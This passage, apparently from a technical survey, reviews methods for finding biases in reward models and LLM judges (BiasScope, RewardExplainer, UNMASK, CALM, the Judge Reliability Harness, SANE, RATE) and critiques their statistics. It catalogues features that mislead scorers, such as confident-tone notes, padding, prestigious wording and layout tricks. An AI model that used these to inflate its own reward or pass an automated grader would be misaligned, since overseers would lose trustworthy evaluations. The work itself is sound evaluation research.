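- preferring longer (or shorter) answers
- preferring information in a particular position
- trusting famous names, institutions or phrases such as "studies show"
- reacting to the name of a well-known AI model
- overlooking bad reasoning if the conclusion is right
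- preferring a positive or negative tone
- giving a response more credit because a label says someone has improved it

To provoke mistakes, the search has a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the worse answer in each pair taken from RewardBench so that it reflects a bias drawn at random from the library. The rewrite must keep the same final answer. The judge then chooses between the two answers and explains its choice.

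When the judge picks the worse answer, BiasScope asks it to explain the decision in more detail. Lai and colleagues expect a model that defends a mistake to reveal more of the faulty reasoning behind it. The teacher reads both explanations, decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake, and if so names and defines it. The teacher then merges duplicates. The longer explanations raised the number of biases found from 43 to 48 for one judge and from 25 to 27 for another.

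A judge's explanation may be a rationalisation that has little to do with the actual cause of its choice. BiasScope therefore treats the names only as candidates. It tests them on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. The teacher rewrites all the wrong answers to reflect the candidate bias, and the search keeps the candidate if

$$\text{Err}(\text{rewritten pairs})>\text{Err}(\text{original pairs}),$$

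where Err is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the wrong answer. Candidates that pass join the library and help to provoke mistakes in the next round. The search runs for at most four rounds.

Because JudgeBench has known correct answers, BiasScope doesn't need a second judge to decide which answer should win. But it can validate a bias only on questions with a correct answer, such as those in mathematics, code and factual knowledge. It also changes only the wrong answers, so it won't detect an attribute that makes a judge reject correct ones.

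Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven open models. The last column shows each judge's average error rate over all the biases the search kept for it.

| Judge | Biases kept | Original error rate | With the biases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
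| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average increase was 6.9 percentage points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had fewer biases, which Lai and colleagues attribute to more stable judgments. Another possible reason is that a weaker judge makes more mistakes, so the teacher reads more explanations and has more chances to name a bias.

### Whether a search with seeds is hypothesis-free

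BiasScope starts with a list of seven biases, so it isn't strictly hypothesis-free. In practice, it matters more whether that list limits what the search can find.

One experiment suggests that the seeds don't limit the search much. Lai and colleagues replaced the seven seeds with five social biases about gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, culture and names, then ran one round on each of three judges. The search mostly found preferences for detail, complexity, familiar methods and attractive presentation, which resemble the results from the original seeds. It returned almost no social biases.

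The instructions to the teacher appear to limit the search more than the seeds do. The teacher must judge whether a "cognitive bias" caused the mistake, and many of the results have names from psychology, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias and moral licensing (feeling entitled to do something wrong after doing something good). A teacher with these instructions seems unlikely to answer "triple spaces between words". The instructions also use length bias to show the correct reply format, so finding length bias in all three judges in the social-bias experiment is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it would have been with a different example.

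Lai and colleagues suggest that the lack of social biases in the results shows, to some extent, that the judges are largely unaffected by them. But the teacher searched for cognitive biases, and nearly half the pairs in RewardBench test reasoning, where a person's name or gender seldom matters. The experiment is stronger evidence that the results don't depend on the seeds than that the judges are fair.

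Some of the names describe errors rather than preferences, and these aren't necessarily biases. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a judge that mistook one method of finding prime numbers for another, and "numerical bias" covers errors in calculation. Other names overlap heavily. The results for Qwen3-8B include elaboration bias, explanation bias, educational bias and educational value bias, which all involve a preference for fuller answers. There are probably far fewer distinct biases than the table lists.

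### Candidates that pass by chance

BiasScope keeps a candidate after any increase in the error rate, however small. Imagine a candidate with no real effect. Rewriting the wrong answers will still change some verdicts, because some pairs are close, and the changes may go either way. If a share $f$ of the verdicts on $H$ pairs change at random, the change in the error rate has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about

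$$\sqrt{f/H}.$$

With 620 pairs and 10% of verdicts changing, this is 1.3 percentage points. The candidate has almost a 50% chance of raising the error rate and entering the library. If it fails, the teacher may propose it again in a later round.

The detailed results for Qwen3-8B contain a likely example. Moral licensing passed with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% for the original pairs, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% across rounds, even though Lai and colleagues used settings meant to make the results reproducible. Moral licensing would have failed against the highest of those baselines. Stereotype bias passed with 37.5%.

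The other 12 biases for this judge raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points, which would be about three standard deviations in the example above, so chance is a poor explanation for most of the list. (One of the 12 is length bias, which was already among the seeds.) Chance is a bigger problem for the totals. The search finds more biases when it covers more data. For Mistral-7B, one round found 12 with a quarter of another dataset and 27 with all of it. Lai and colleagues take this to mean that larger datasets reveal a broader range of biases. But more data also gives the teacher more chances to propose candidates, and about half of the inert ones would pass.

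The average increases in the table are also somewhat too large, because the search selected biases that raised the error rate on JudgeBench and the table reports the error rate on the same pairs. The average increase would be positive even if none of the candidates had any effect. In the example, it would be about one point, which is too small to explain increases of 4.5 to 10.8 points. Using a separate set of pairs for the final measurement, as Wang and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

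### Other explanations for the higher error rates

Even a reliable increase might come from something other than the named bias. Lai and colleagues checked three possibilities.

The teacher might accidentally correct a wrong answer, and a judge that chose it would then be right. To check for this, another model compared the answers in samples for three biases. The two answers were equivalent in 8.5% of the rewritten pairs and 6.6% of the original pairs. This difference of about two points is too small to explain most of the increases, but it is larger than the increases for moral licensing and stereotype bias.

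The teacher might also introduce biases of its own. If so, they argue, a weaker teacher should introduce more of them. They tried a larger and a smaller version of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and the larger one found more biases and raised error rates further. But this could also happen if stronger teachers simply write more convincing wrong answers, since the rewriting instructions ask for clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness whatever the bias. A control in which the teacher improved the answer without any named bias would have tested this directly. Moral licensing and stereotype bias provide some evidence against this explanation, since the teacher rewrote those answers under the same instructions and the error rate hardly changed.

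Length is the hardest of the three. In one test, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals. Lai and colleagues cut them to roughly the original length and measured the error rates again, this time on RewardBench.

| Judge | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten, then cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length is not the key factor, because the error rates remained slightly higher than the originals. Yet cutting the answers removed 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral. The contribution of length remains unclear, because an answer that stops in the middle is also a worse answer, and any sensible judge would choose it less often. Rewriting the answers again at a fixed length would be a better comparison.

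Some evidence suggests that the biases are useful for training. Lai and colleagues trained two judges with DPO on preference data in which the teacher had rewritten the worse answers to reflect the discovered biases. Mistral's error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, and Llama's from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the unmodified preference data instead raised the error rates to 20.6% for Mistral and 23.2% for Llama.

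### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build a harder test for judges. They rewrote the wrong answer in each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs ten times, once for each of ten biases found in the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B. From the resulting 6,200 pairs, they kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. Four researchers reviewed these and removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178 pairs. The reviewers' agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

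Five stronger models from 2024 and 2025 had error rates that were on average 25.9 percentage points higher on JudgeBench-Pro than on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%. The error rates of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also rose above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-V3.1's reached 47.5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best, with its error rate rising from 11.9% to 20.4%.

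The results show that examples built from a small open model's biases can also mislead much larger models. A developer could therefore save compute by searching on a small model and testing the results on a large one. But the 25.9-point increase also reflects how the pairs were selected. JudgeBench-Pro contains only pairs that had already misled Qwen3-32B twice, while the original JudgeBench has no such filter. Some of those pairs were probably hard before anyone rewrote them, and a hard pair could enter the new test up to ten times. Applying the same filter to the original pairs would show how much of the increase comes from selection.

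### Training a model to explain scores

Wang and colleagues' search starts over for each topic and reward model. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's choices. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and lists features that may have given one response the higher score.

It first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. He and colleagues then test the explanations it generates itself in both directions. They add the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that score. Explanations that pass both tests become positive examples for further training, and the rest become negative examples.

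For one reward model, this second stage increased the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. An explanation passes a test if the score changes in the expected direction, however slightly. About a quarter of explanations would pass both tests if edits moved scores up or down at random. So 48% is a real improvement, but more than half of the explanations are unsupported.

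To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. People's choices, not a second model's, therefore determined what counted as wrong. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining explanations into six candidate biases:

- padding
- polished or prestigious language
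- repeating the user's own context
- broadening the answer beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

He and colleagues describe the explanations as free of predefined attributes. The explainer doesn't choose from a fixed list, but its training contained strong hints. The instructions for generating explanations list unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training examples came from datasets of known reward hacks. Finding padding, prestigious language and assertive wording is therefore not very surprising. The instructions don't mention repeating the user's context or broadening the answer, so these are better candidates for discoveries.

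Training the reward model on examples of the six biases raised its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

### Describing a pattern as code

Two models may disagree about which responses have "polished language". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring each candidate pattern to be a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as a minimum number of list items. *UNMASK* then runs every pattern on the whole dataset and keeps those associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a separate part of the data.

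Ravuru and Srivastava designed the method for text classifiers, but they also ran its discovery stage on the preference pairs in RewardBench 2. Without being given any known reward model biases, it found patterns involving length, formatting and refusals. In the benchmark's factual accuracy section, the main pattern was Markdown headings. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred.

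These patterns were found in the data, and the experiment did not involve a reward model. Some of them may be reasonable, since refusing is often the better response to a dangerous request. A model also doesn't necessarily use every pattern available to it. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava studied two classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, a very strong association. But when they edited the pattern out of the text, neither classifier's predictions changed as they would have if it had relied on the pattern.

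Code makes some biases easier to express and others impossible. A single line can detect triple spaces without the ambiguity of a verbal description. Code can also find quotation marks and the name of an agency, but it can't check whether the agency made the statement. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style. None of their 95 candidate patterns survived in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following. They point out that the data there may contain no superficial patterns, or may contain patterns that their code can't express, and that the search can't distinguish between the two cases.

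## Audits against stated properties

An audit's results depend on who writes the properties and how well the properties fit the scorer. Researchers first wrote fixed lists of properties by hand, to use on any scorer. By October 2026, a language model could write a separate list for each scorer.

### Three kinds of test

The usual vocabulary comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester lists capabilities, such as handling negation, and tries to write three kinds of test for each:

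- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple inputs with known answers. A toxicity scorer should give "You are a worthless idiot" a high score and "The meeting starts at noon" a low one.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing "Leeds" with "Lyon" in an insult about someone's driving should leave the toxicity score unchanged.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. Adding "and everyone despises you" to a message should not lower its toxicity score.

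Invariance and directional tests are both metamorphic relations, like the rules that Zhong and Rigger used to test databases. If $s$ is the scorer, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the changed one, the two toxicity examples become

$$|s(x')-s(x)|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x')\ge s(x)-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for random variation.

A scorer that gives every text a 3 always satisfies both formulas. A minimum functionality test would catch it, and so would a directional test that requires the score to rise by some minimum amount. The weaker directional test, which CheckList uses for sentiment, detects only changes in the wrong direction. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) therefore recommends separate evidence about how a judge treats clones and how useful it is for a given task. In one study of 102 cases, the judge passed every clone test but failed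 both strict tests of usefulness.

Simple tests can expose faults that don't show up in an accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues found that two research models failed simple negation tests, even though they were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of ordinary benchmark sentences containing a negation. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misread 90% to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

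### A property has to fit the criterion

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), which describes a system for generating tests of LLM judges, uses the contrast between coverage and concision to explain why one test of verbosity can't serve every scorer. If a summary of a council meeting leaves out an important vote on a new bridge, adding a sentence about the vote should raise the summary's coverage score but lower its concision score. Similarly, layout may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it looks professional.

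The expected effect of a change also depends on the form of the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave a sentiment label at "positive". If the system instead graded sentiment from 1 to 10, the same change should probably raise the grade.

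Properties are harder to write for a general reward model because its score represents overall preference, not one criterion. Whether headings should raise that score depends on what people like. *Judging the Judges* assumed they should not, and expected a tie between Markdown and plain versions of the same answer. Four of its five judges strongly favored Markdown. To check the assumption, two people read 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The sample is small, but few audits check whether people agree with the property being tested.

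A tester who doesn't want to claim that a change leaves a response equally good can require only that the better of two responses stay better. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models, includes changes that preserve this ranking but may affect the quality of the responses. The top reward models on RewardBench were all brittle under minor changes that preserved either the meaning or the ranking.

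### Fifteen attributes for reward models

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, listed 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. They took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words and rewrote the text around them, making the higher-ranked response worse or the lower-ranked response better. Jiang and colleagues called a rewrite a counterfactual if it reversed the ranking and a semifactual if it did not. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs whose ranking its rewrites reverse.

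A reversal can be correct, since a good response that becomes harmful enough should lose. The flip rates describe what a reward model reacts to. One of the three small models in the study was trained on harmlessness data, and on that data it was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer. The other two models showed a different pattern, which is some evidence that the method measures a real difference between models.

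The individual scores revealed clearer errors. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the model trained on harmlessness data gave a good response a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. The flip rate misses such errors, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because a response that already ranks first still ranks first when its score rises, so the rewrite counts as a semifactual. A directional test on the scores would catch them.

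They also compared their method with asking GPT-4o for 15 random changes. On a helpfulness dataset, the named attributes produced at least one reversal for 98% of the lower-ranked responses, compared with 23% for random changes. For higher-ranked responses, the named attributes did so for 81% and random changes for 84%. Random changes often make a response worse but rarely make it better, so most of the advantage probably came from telling GPT-4o whether to improve or worsen the response, rather than from the list of attributes.

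### Twelve biases for judges

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, compiled twelve biases of LLM judges into an automated audit called CALM. Some concern the answer itself:

- its position
- its length
- its emotional tone
- invented citations
- bad reasoning that reaches the right result

Others concern information around the answer, such as the name of the model that wrote it, a claimed majority opinion, the author's identity, irrelevant details about the author, or a label saying the answer has been refined. The last two are a judge's preference for its own answers and a change in its verdict when it reasons step by step. None of the twelve concerns formatting.

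For most of the biases, CALM measures a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. It also asks the judge the original question again to get a consistency rate. The second figure is essential for interpreting the first. These are the results for one of the six judges, GPT-4-Turbo:

| Change | Verdicts that stayed the same | Same verdict with no change |
|---|---:|---:|
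| Emotional tone added | 65.3% | 99.0% |
| "90% believe" one answer is better | 63.8% | 85.6% |
| Model names shown | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Author's identity stated | 85.5% | 85.6% |

The judge changed its verdict on about 14% of pairs when it saw the model names, but it did so just as often when nothing had changed. An audit without the repeated question could have reported two biases for which these data give no evidence. (The first row has a different baseline because it uses questions with factual answers, where one response was clearly better.)

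The robustness rate measures a judge's sensitivity but does not show whether the judge became less accurate, because it counts all changed verdicts alike, even those that correct an error. A verdict that stays the same can also be wrong.

### The same twelve biases for judges of code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) solved part of this problem in *Bias in the Loop*. They adapted CALM's list to 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, where the correct answer was already known from running tests or comparing outputs. In each condition, they left both answers unchanged and added notes describing them to the judge's prompt. In one note, they wrote that assistant A "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" while B was hesitant. They then swapped the answers, so that each description applied sometimes to the correct answer and sometimes to the wrong one.

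Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on code generation. The last two columns follow from the first two if we ignore the roughly 1% of replies without a readable verdict.

| Note about A | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct | Average accuracy | Chooses A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 92% |
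| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 29% |

With the confident-tone note, the judge chose A almost regardless of the code. Describing A as long and detailed had the opposite effect, although lists of biases usually describe a preference for length. But the average for the first row is only slightly better than guessing, so this judge could hardly tell correct code from incorrect code to begin with, and it had little evidence to weigh against the notes. It would have failed a minimum functionality test and been ruled out before anyone measured its biases.

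The notes affected Qwen3-4B, a somewhat better judge, most on hard pairs. On easy repair tasks, a note calling A a refined version raised its accuracy by 3 points when A was correct and lowered it by 2 when B was correct. On hard tasks, the note raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered it by 18 in the same two cases.

To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested the third judge, a GPT model, only on pairs in which A was correct. The confident-tone note raised its accuracy on code generation from 80% to 89%. Without results on the swapped pairs, this increase could mean either better judgment or a stronger bias towards A. Zhao and colleagues interpret such increases as evidence of bias, which is plausible given the other two judges' results, but the GPT results alone don't establish it.

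### The Judge Reliability Harness

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation describe an open-source tool they built. A user supplies a dataset and a judge, and the tool generates tests from a fixed set of recipes. Some tests check consistency by changing the layout, paraphrasing the text, making it longer or shorter, or submitting an exact duplicate. The label flip test instead rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the judge's rubric, and the judge must change its verdict to pass. Another test generates examples for each level of a grading scale.

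One of the layout tests inserts clusters of extra spaces within lines, so a fixed list can include the spacing flaw. The harness might even detect the flaw where Wang and colleagues' average over 20 topics would not, because an invariance test counts every changed score as a failure, whether it rises or falls.

Dev and colleagues ran the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the four judges' average scores on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6.

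| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact duplicate | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not run |

They conclude that no judge is uniformly reliable and that layout changes generally do more damage than changes in wording. The results support the first conclusion, but the second holds only for HarmBench, since paraphrases did more damage on FORTRESS. The essay scores on duplicates were about as low as those on the layout tests, so layout may not explain the low scores there. Each test used only about ten examples per benchmark. If a judge passes eight out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 44% to 97%.

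The harness can also edit records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The records here came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in these tests, correctly passed 15 of 16 records edited to satisfy the rubric but caught only 11 of 16 edited to break it. GPT-4o and Llama caught 14 of the 16 violations. The tests needed a lot of human work, since reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations.

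### Deriving tests for each scorer

The lists from CALM and the harness don't change with the scorer being tested. A longer list helps only if someone can select the right entries. Ludwick and Hsiao report that *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and ran 38 of them.

SANE starts from six general requirements: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. Monotonicity, for example, means that adding more of what a scorer measures shouldn't lower its score. An AI agent, here Claude Opus 5, works out what the requirements imply for a particular scorer:

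1. It reads the scorer's written criterion, its implementation and some typical inputs.
2. It lists the capabilities that the scorer needs.
3. For each capability, it writes recipes. A recipe describes a change to a text and the expected effect on the score.
4. It applies each recipe to real texts to produce test cases. A recipe and its cases form a test family.

For a toxicity scorer, the agent identified "implicit toxicity without profanity" as a capability. In one test case, it took a neutral sentence about a neighborhood energy program and added a remark that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room" and should receive its material in very large print, with pictures. After this change, the toxicity score must not fall by more than the allowance for noise.

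This test has the weakness of the lenient directional form. A scorer that fails to detect the insult will give both versions the same low score and pass. To learn whether the scorer detects polite contempt, the tester would have to require the score to increase.

### Checking the generated tests

An agent that writes its own tests can write bad ones, so SANE checks each test in three ways before using it:

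- $A$: the recipe and its expected effect fit the scorer's criterion.
- $Z$: the changed text actually carries out the recipe.
- $I$: the expected effect applies to this particular text.

A case is valid only if it passes all three. The probability that a candidate yields a valid case is therefore

$$P(A,Z,I)=P(A)\,P(Z\mid A)\,P(I\mid A,Z).$$

For SANE, this was 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987, or about 57%. Ludwick and Hsiao ran the same checks on tests from the Judge Reliability Harness, which gave 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986, or about 61%. SANE's recipes fit the criterion more often, but the agent carried them out less reliably. When the agent carried out a suitable recipe, the expected effect almost always applied.

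The comparison covered five scorers, one each for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 source examples, without human review. Ludwick and Hsiao checked ten cases for each suitable recipe and accepted a family if at least six of the ten were valid. A family counted as detecting a fault if the scorer violated the expected effect in at least one valid case.

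| | SANE | Harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate families | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that detected a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated, if all ten cases must be valid | 22 | 14 |
| Detected a fault, under that stricter rule | 8 | 7 |

The harness generated its 35 candidates by applying the same seven recipes to each of five scorers. About 60% of each system's candidates passed validation, so SANE's lead comes from proposing more tests that fit each scorer. SANE found faults in all five scorers, while the harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity scorers.

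The harness did better per test. Ten of its 21 validated families detected a fault (48%), compared with 31 of SANE's 77 (40%). For coherence, the figures were three of four for the harness and four of eleven for SANE. General recipes can evidently be very effective when they suit the scorer. These figures would favor the harness for someone who can run only a few coherence tests, though four families are too few to be confident.

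The results also depend on the rule for accepting a family. Requiring all ten cases to be valid leaves SANE with eight fault-detecting families and the harness with seven. That rule is very strict, and a valid case can reveal a fault even if others in its family are badly made. But the small gap suggests that much of SANE's advantage comes from recipes the agent could carry out only some of the time.

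Noise might account for some of the detected faults, because Ludwick and Hsiao ran each scorer only once per input. If random variation alone broke the expected relation in 5% of cases, a family with ten valid cases would have a 40% chance of counting as fault-detecting. The noise allowance is meant to prevent this, and the harness detected no faults in two scorers, which suggests that false detections weren't that common. Rerunning the apparent failures would settle the matter with little extra work.

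A larger uncertainty is that a language model, GPT-5.2, did the validity checks. It made each decision three times, and the majority won. At the correlation that *SynthAVE* measured within a model family, three votes equal only about 1.5 independent ones. If GPT-5.2 applies the wrong definition of "professional", it will probably approve the same bad recipe all three times. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotation would give an independent estimate of these errors.

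### Agreement with human labels

Ludwick and Hsiao used human labels to check whether the faithfulness tests could separate better judges from worse ones. They ranked 11 judge models by how many of the tests each passed, then ranked the same models on FaithBench, a dataset of summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. They left out Claude Opus 5, which had written the tests.

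SANE's ranking had a correlation of 0.852 with FaithBench's. The harness's ranking had a correlation of 0.100 with FaithBench's, which, with only 11 models, is indistinguishable from no relationship. Judges of quite different quality all passed most of the harness's tests, while their pass rates on SANE's tests spanned a range nearly three times as wide.

This result is the best evidence in the study that generated tests measure something people care about, since the human labels don't depend on GPT-5.2. It doesn't show that each fault is real, because some bad tests could remain in the set without much effect on the judges' ranking.

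The comparison with the harness is also somewhat uneven, because SANE had 165 valid faithfulness cases and the harness had 55. If a judge passes 90% of its tests, the standard error of its pass rate is about 4 points with 55 cases and 2.3 points with 165. Judges with similar pass rates could easily swap ranks in the smaller set. Repeating the ranking with random samples of 55 SANE cases would show how much of the difference comes from the number of tests.

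Ludwick and Hsiao made a comparison to human labels only for faithfulness. The claim that SANE works better for toxicity and professionalism is based on the number of faults.

### Whether SANE is still an audit

SANE makes the contrast between search and audit less clear. It works without a supplied list of attributes to test and can propose one that no human tester considered, which is much of the appeal of hypothesis-free search. Like Wang and colleagues' method, it uses one language model to generate candidates and another to decide which results to trust.

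However, Wang and colleagues' search gets its candidates from scored responses, while SANE derives its recipes from the criterion and decides the expected effect before it runs the scorer. If a reward model rewards an odd feature, the scores can lead Wang and colleagues' search towards it. SANE would find the feature only if the agent happened to include it, perhaps while looking for harmless changes to test robustness.

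Both methods rely on a model's judgment. An advantage of starting from the criterion, as SANE does, is that this judgment concerns a written claim, such as "adding an insult should not make a text less toxic", which a person can read and reject without seeing any scores.

SANE writes properties automatically, but it is still an audit because somebody must first state what the scorer is for. That was easy for the five scorers in the study, which each had one named criterion. A general reward model is trained on thousands of choices, and the nearest thing it has to a specification is the guidelines given to the people who made those choices. "Helpful, honest and harmless" would give the agent much less to work with than "toxic", so the agent's recipes would depend more on its own idea of a good answer. Ludwick and Hsiao did not test a reward model, so it isn't known how much this matters.

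### Known flaws and missing reactions

Critics object that fixed lists can find only known flaws, and the lists' developers partly agree. Ribeiro and colleagues say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and *reWordBench* acknowledges that there are always more kinds of change to try.

A list of capabilities can help testers find faults that the list does not name. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about, although the product was mature and the team already had its own tests for negation. The team also thought of new tests while working through the capabilities, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou". In a separate experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing another model. Those who received a list of capabilities found an average of 5.5 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for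 those who did not.

Audits can also detect when a scorer fails to react to a change, which a search for biases may miss. Suppose a reward model gives the same score to a correct answer and to a copy with a wrong sum. Wang and colleagues' search would report nothing, because it looks only for attributes that raise the score. An audit against the property "a wrong sum should lower the score" would expose the problem.

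Dev and colleagues' label flips suggest that such failures are common. On FORTRESS, the four judges gave the correct verdict on only half of the responses rewritten to break the rubric, and individual judges ranged from 30% to 70%. If the rewrites did break the rubric, the judges missed serious changes in content, and their errors can be explained without appealing to irrelevant features of the text.

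Developers can also repeat an audit against a stated property. They can run the same cases on next month's version of a judge, or on two judges side by side, whereas a new search may follow a different path and return different biases. The results are comparable only if the cases stay fixed. SANE writes a new set of tests for each scorer, so a pass rate of 90% for a toxicity scorer and 80% for a fluency scorer doesn't mean that the first is better. The 11 judges in the faithfulness experiment could be compared because they were all given the same tests.

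Passing a test supports only a narrow claim. The three commercial sentiment services correctly labeled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, while one of the research models always labeled them negative when the person was black, gay, lesbian or an atheist. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the commercial services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

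## False alarms and missed faults

A search or an audit can report a fault that the reward model or judge doesn't have, which is a false alarm, or miss one that it does have. Recall, the share of existing faults that a method finds, measures only missed faults, so a method that flags everything has perfect recall.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured how often language models raise false alarms and miss bugs when reviewing code that describes digital circuits. Twelve models saw a correct and a buggy version of each of 114 designs, one at a time, and judged whether the code met its specification. Altogether they accepted buggy code 59 times and rejected correct code 325 times. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but also rejected 59% of the correct versions.

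In this test, where half of the code versions were buggy, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13.2% of the correct versions. False alarms matter more when bugs are rare. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 versions were buggy, it would flag all 100 along with about 1,300 correct ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

Even a correct alarm can come with the wrong explanation. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy versions but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. Repeating the question didn't help the models Mahmud tested this way, because five samples from the same model agreed on 93–94% of items. Asking for the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised the accuracy of three weaker models by an average of 8 percentage points.

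### Rewrites that change too much

An audit that compares rewritten responses may blame the wrong attribute if a rewrite changes more than it should.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review, switching the first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse, and it also corrected the typos. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. A simple comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

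Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Let $y$ be the original response, $y^-$ the version without the attribute, and $y^{-+}$ the version of $y^-$ with the attribute put back. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y^-) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x,y^{-+})-r(x,y^-).$$

In the example, the second rewrite restored "It was great" but not the typos, and scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero, as it should be. When Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

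The double-rewrite method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes the attribute, and that the effect of these changes on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. A rewriter that corrects typos in both cases satisfies the first assumption. But adding a warning lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, so rewriting twice can't separate the warning's effect from that of length.

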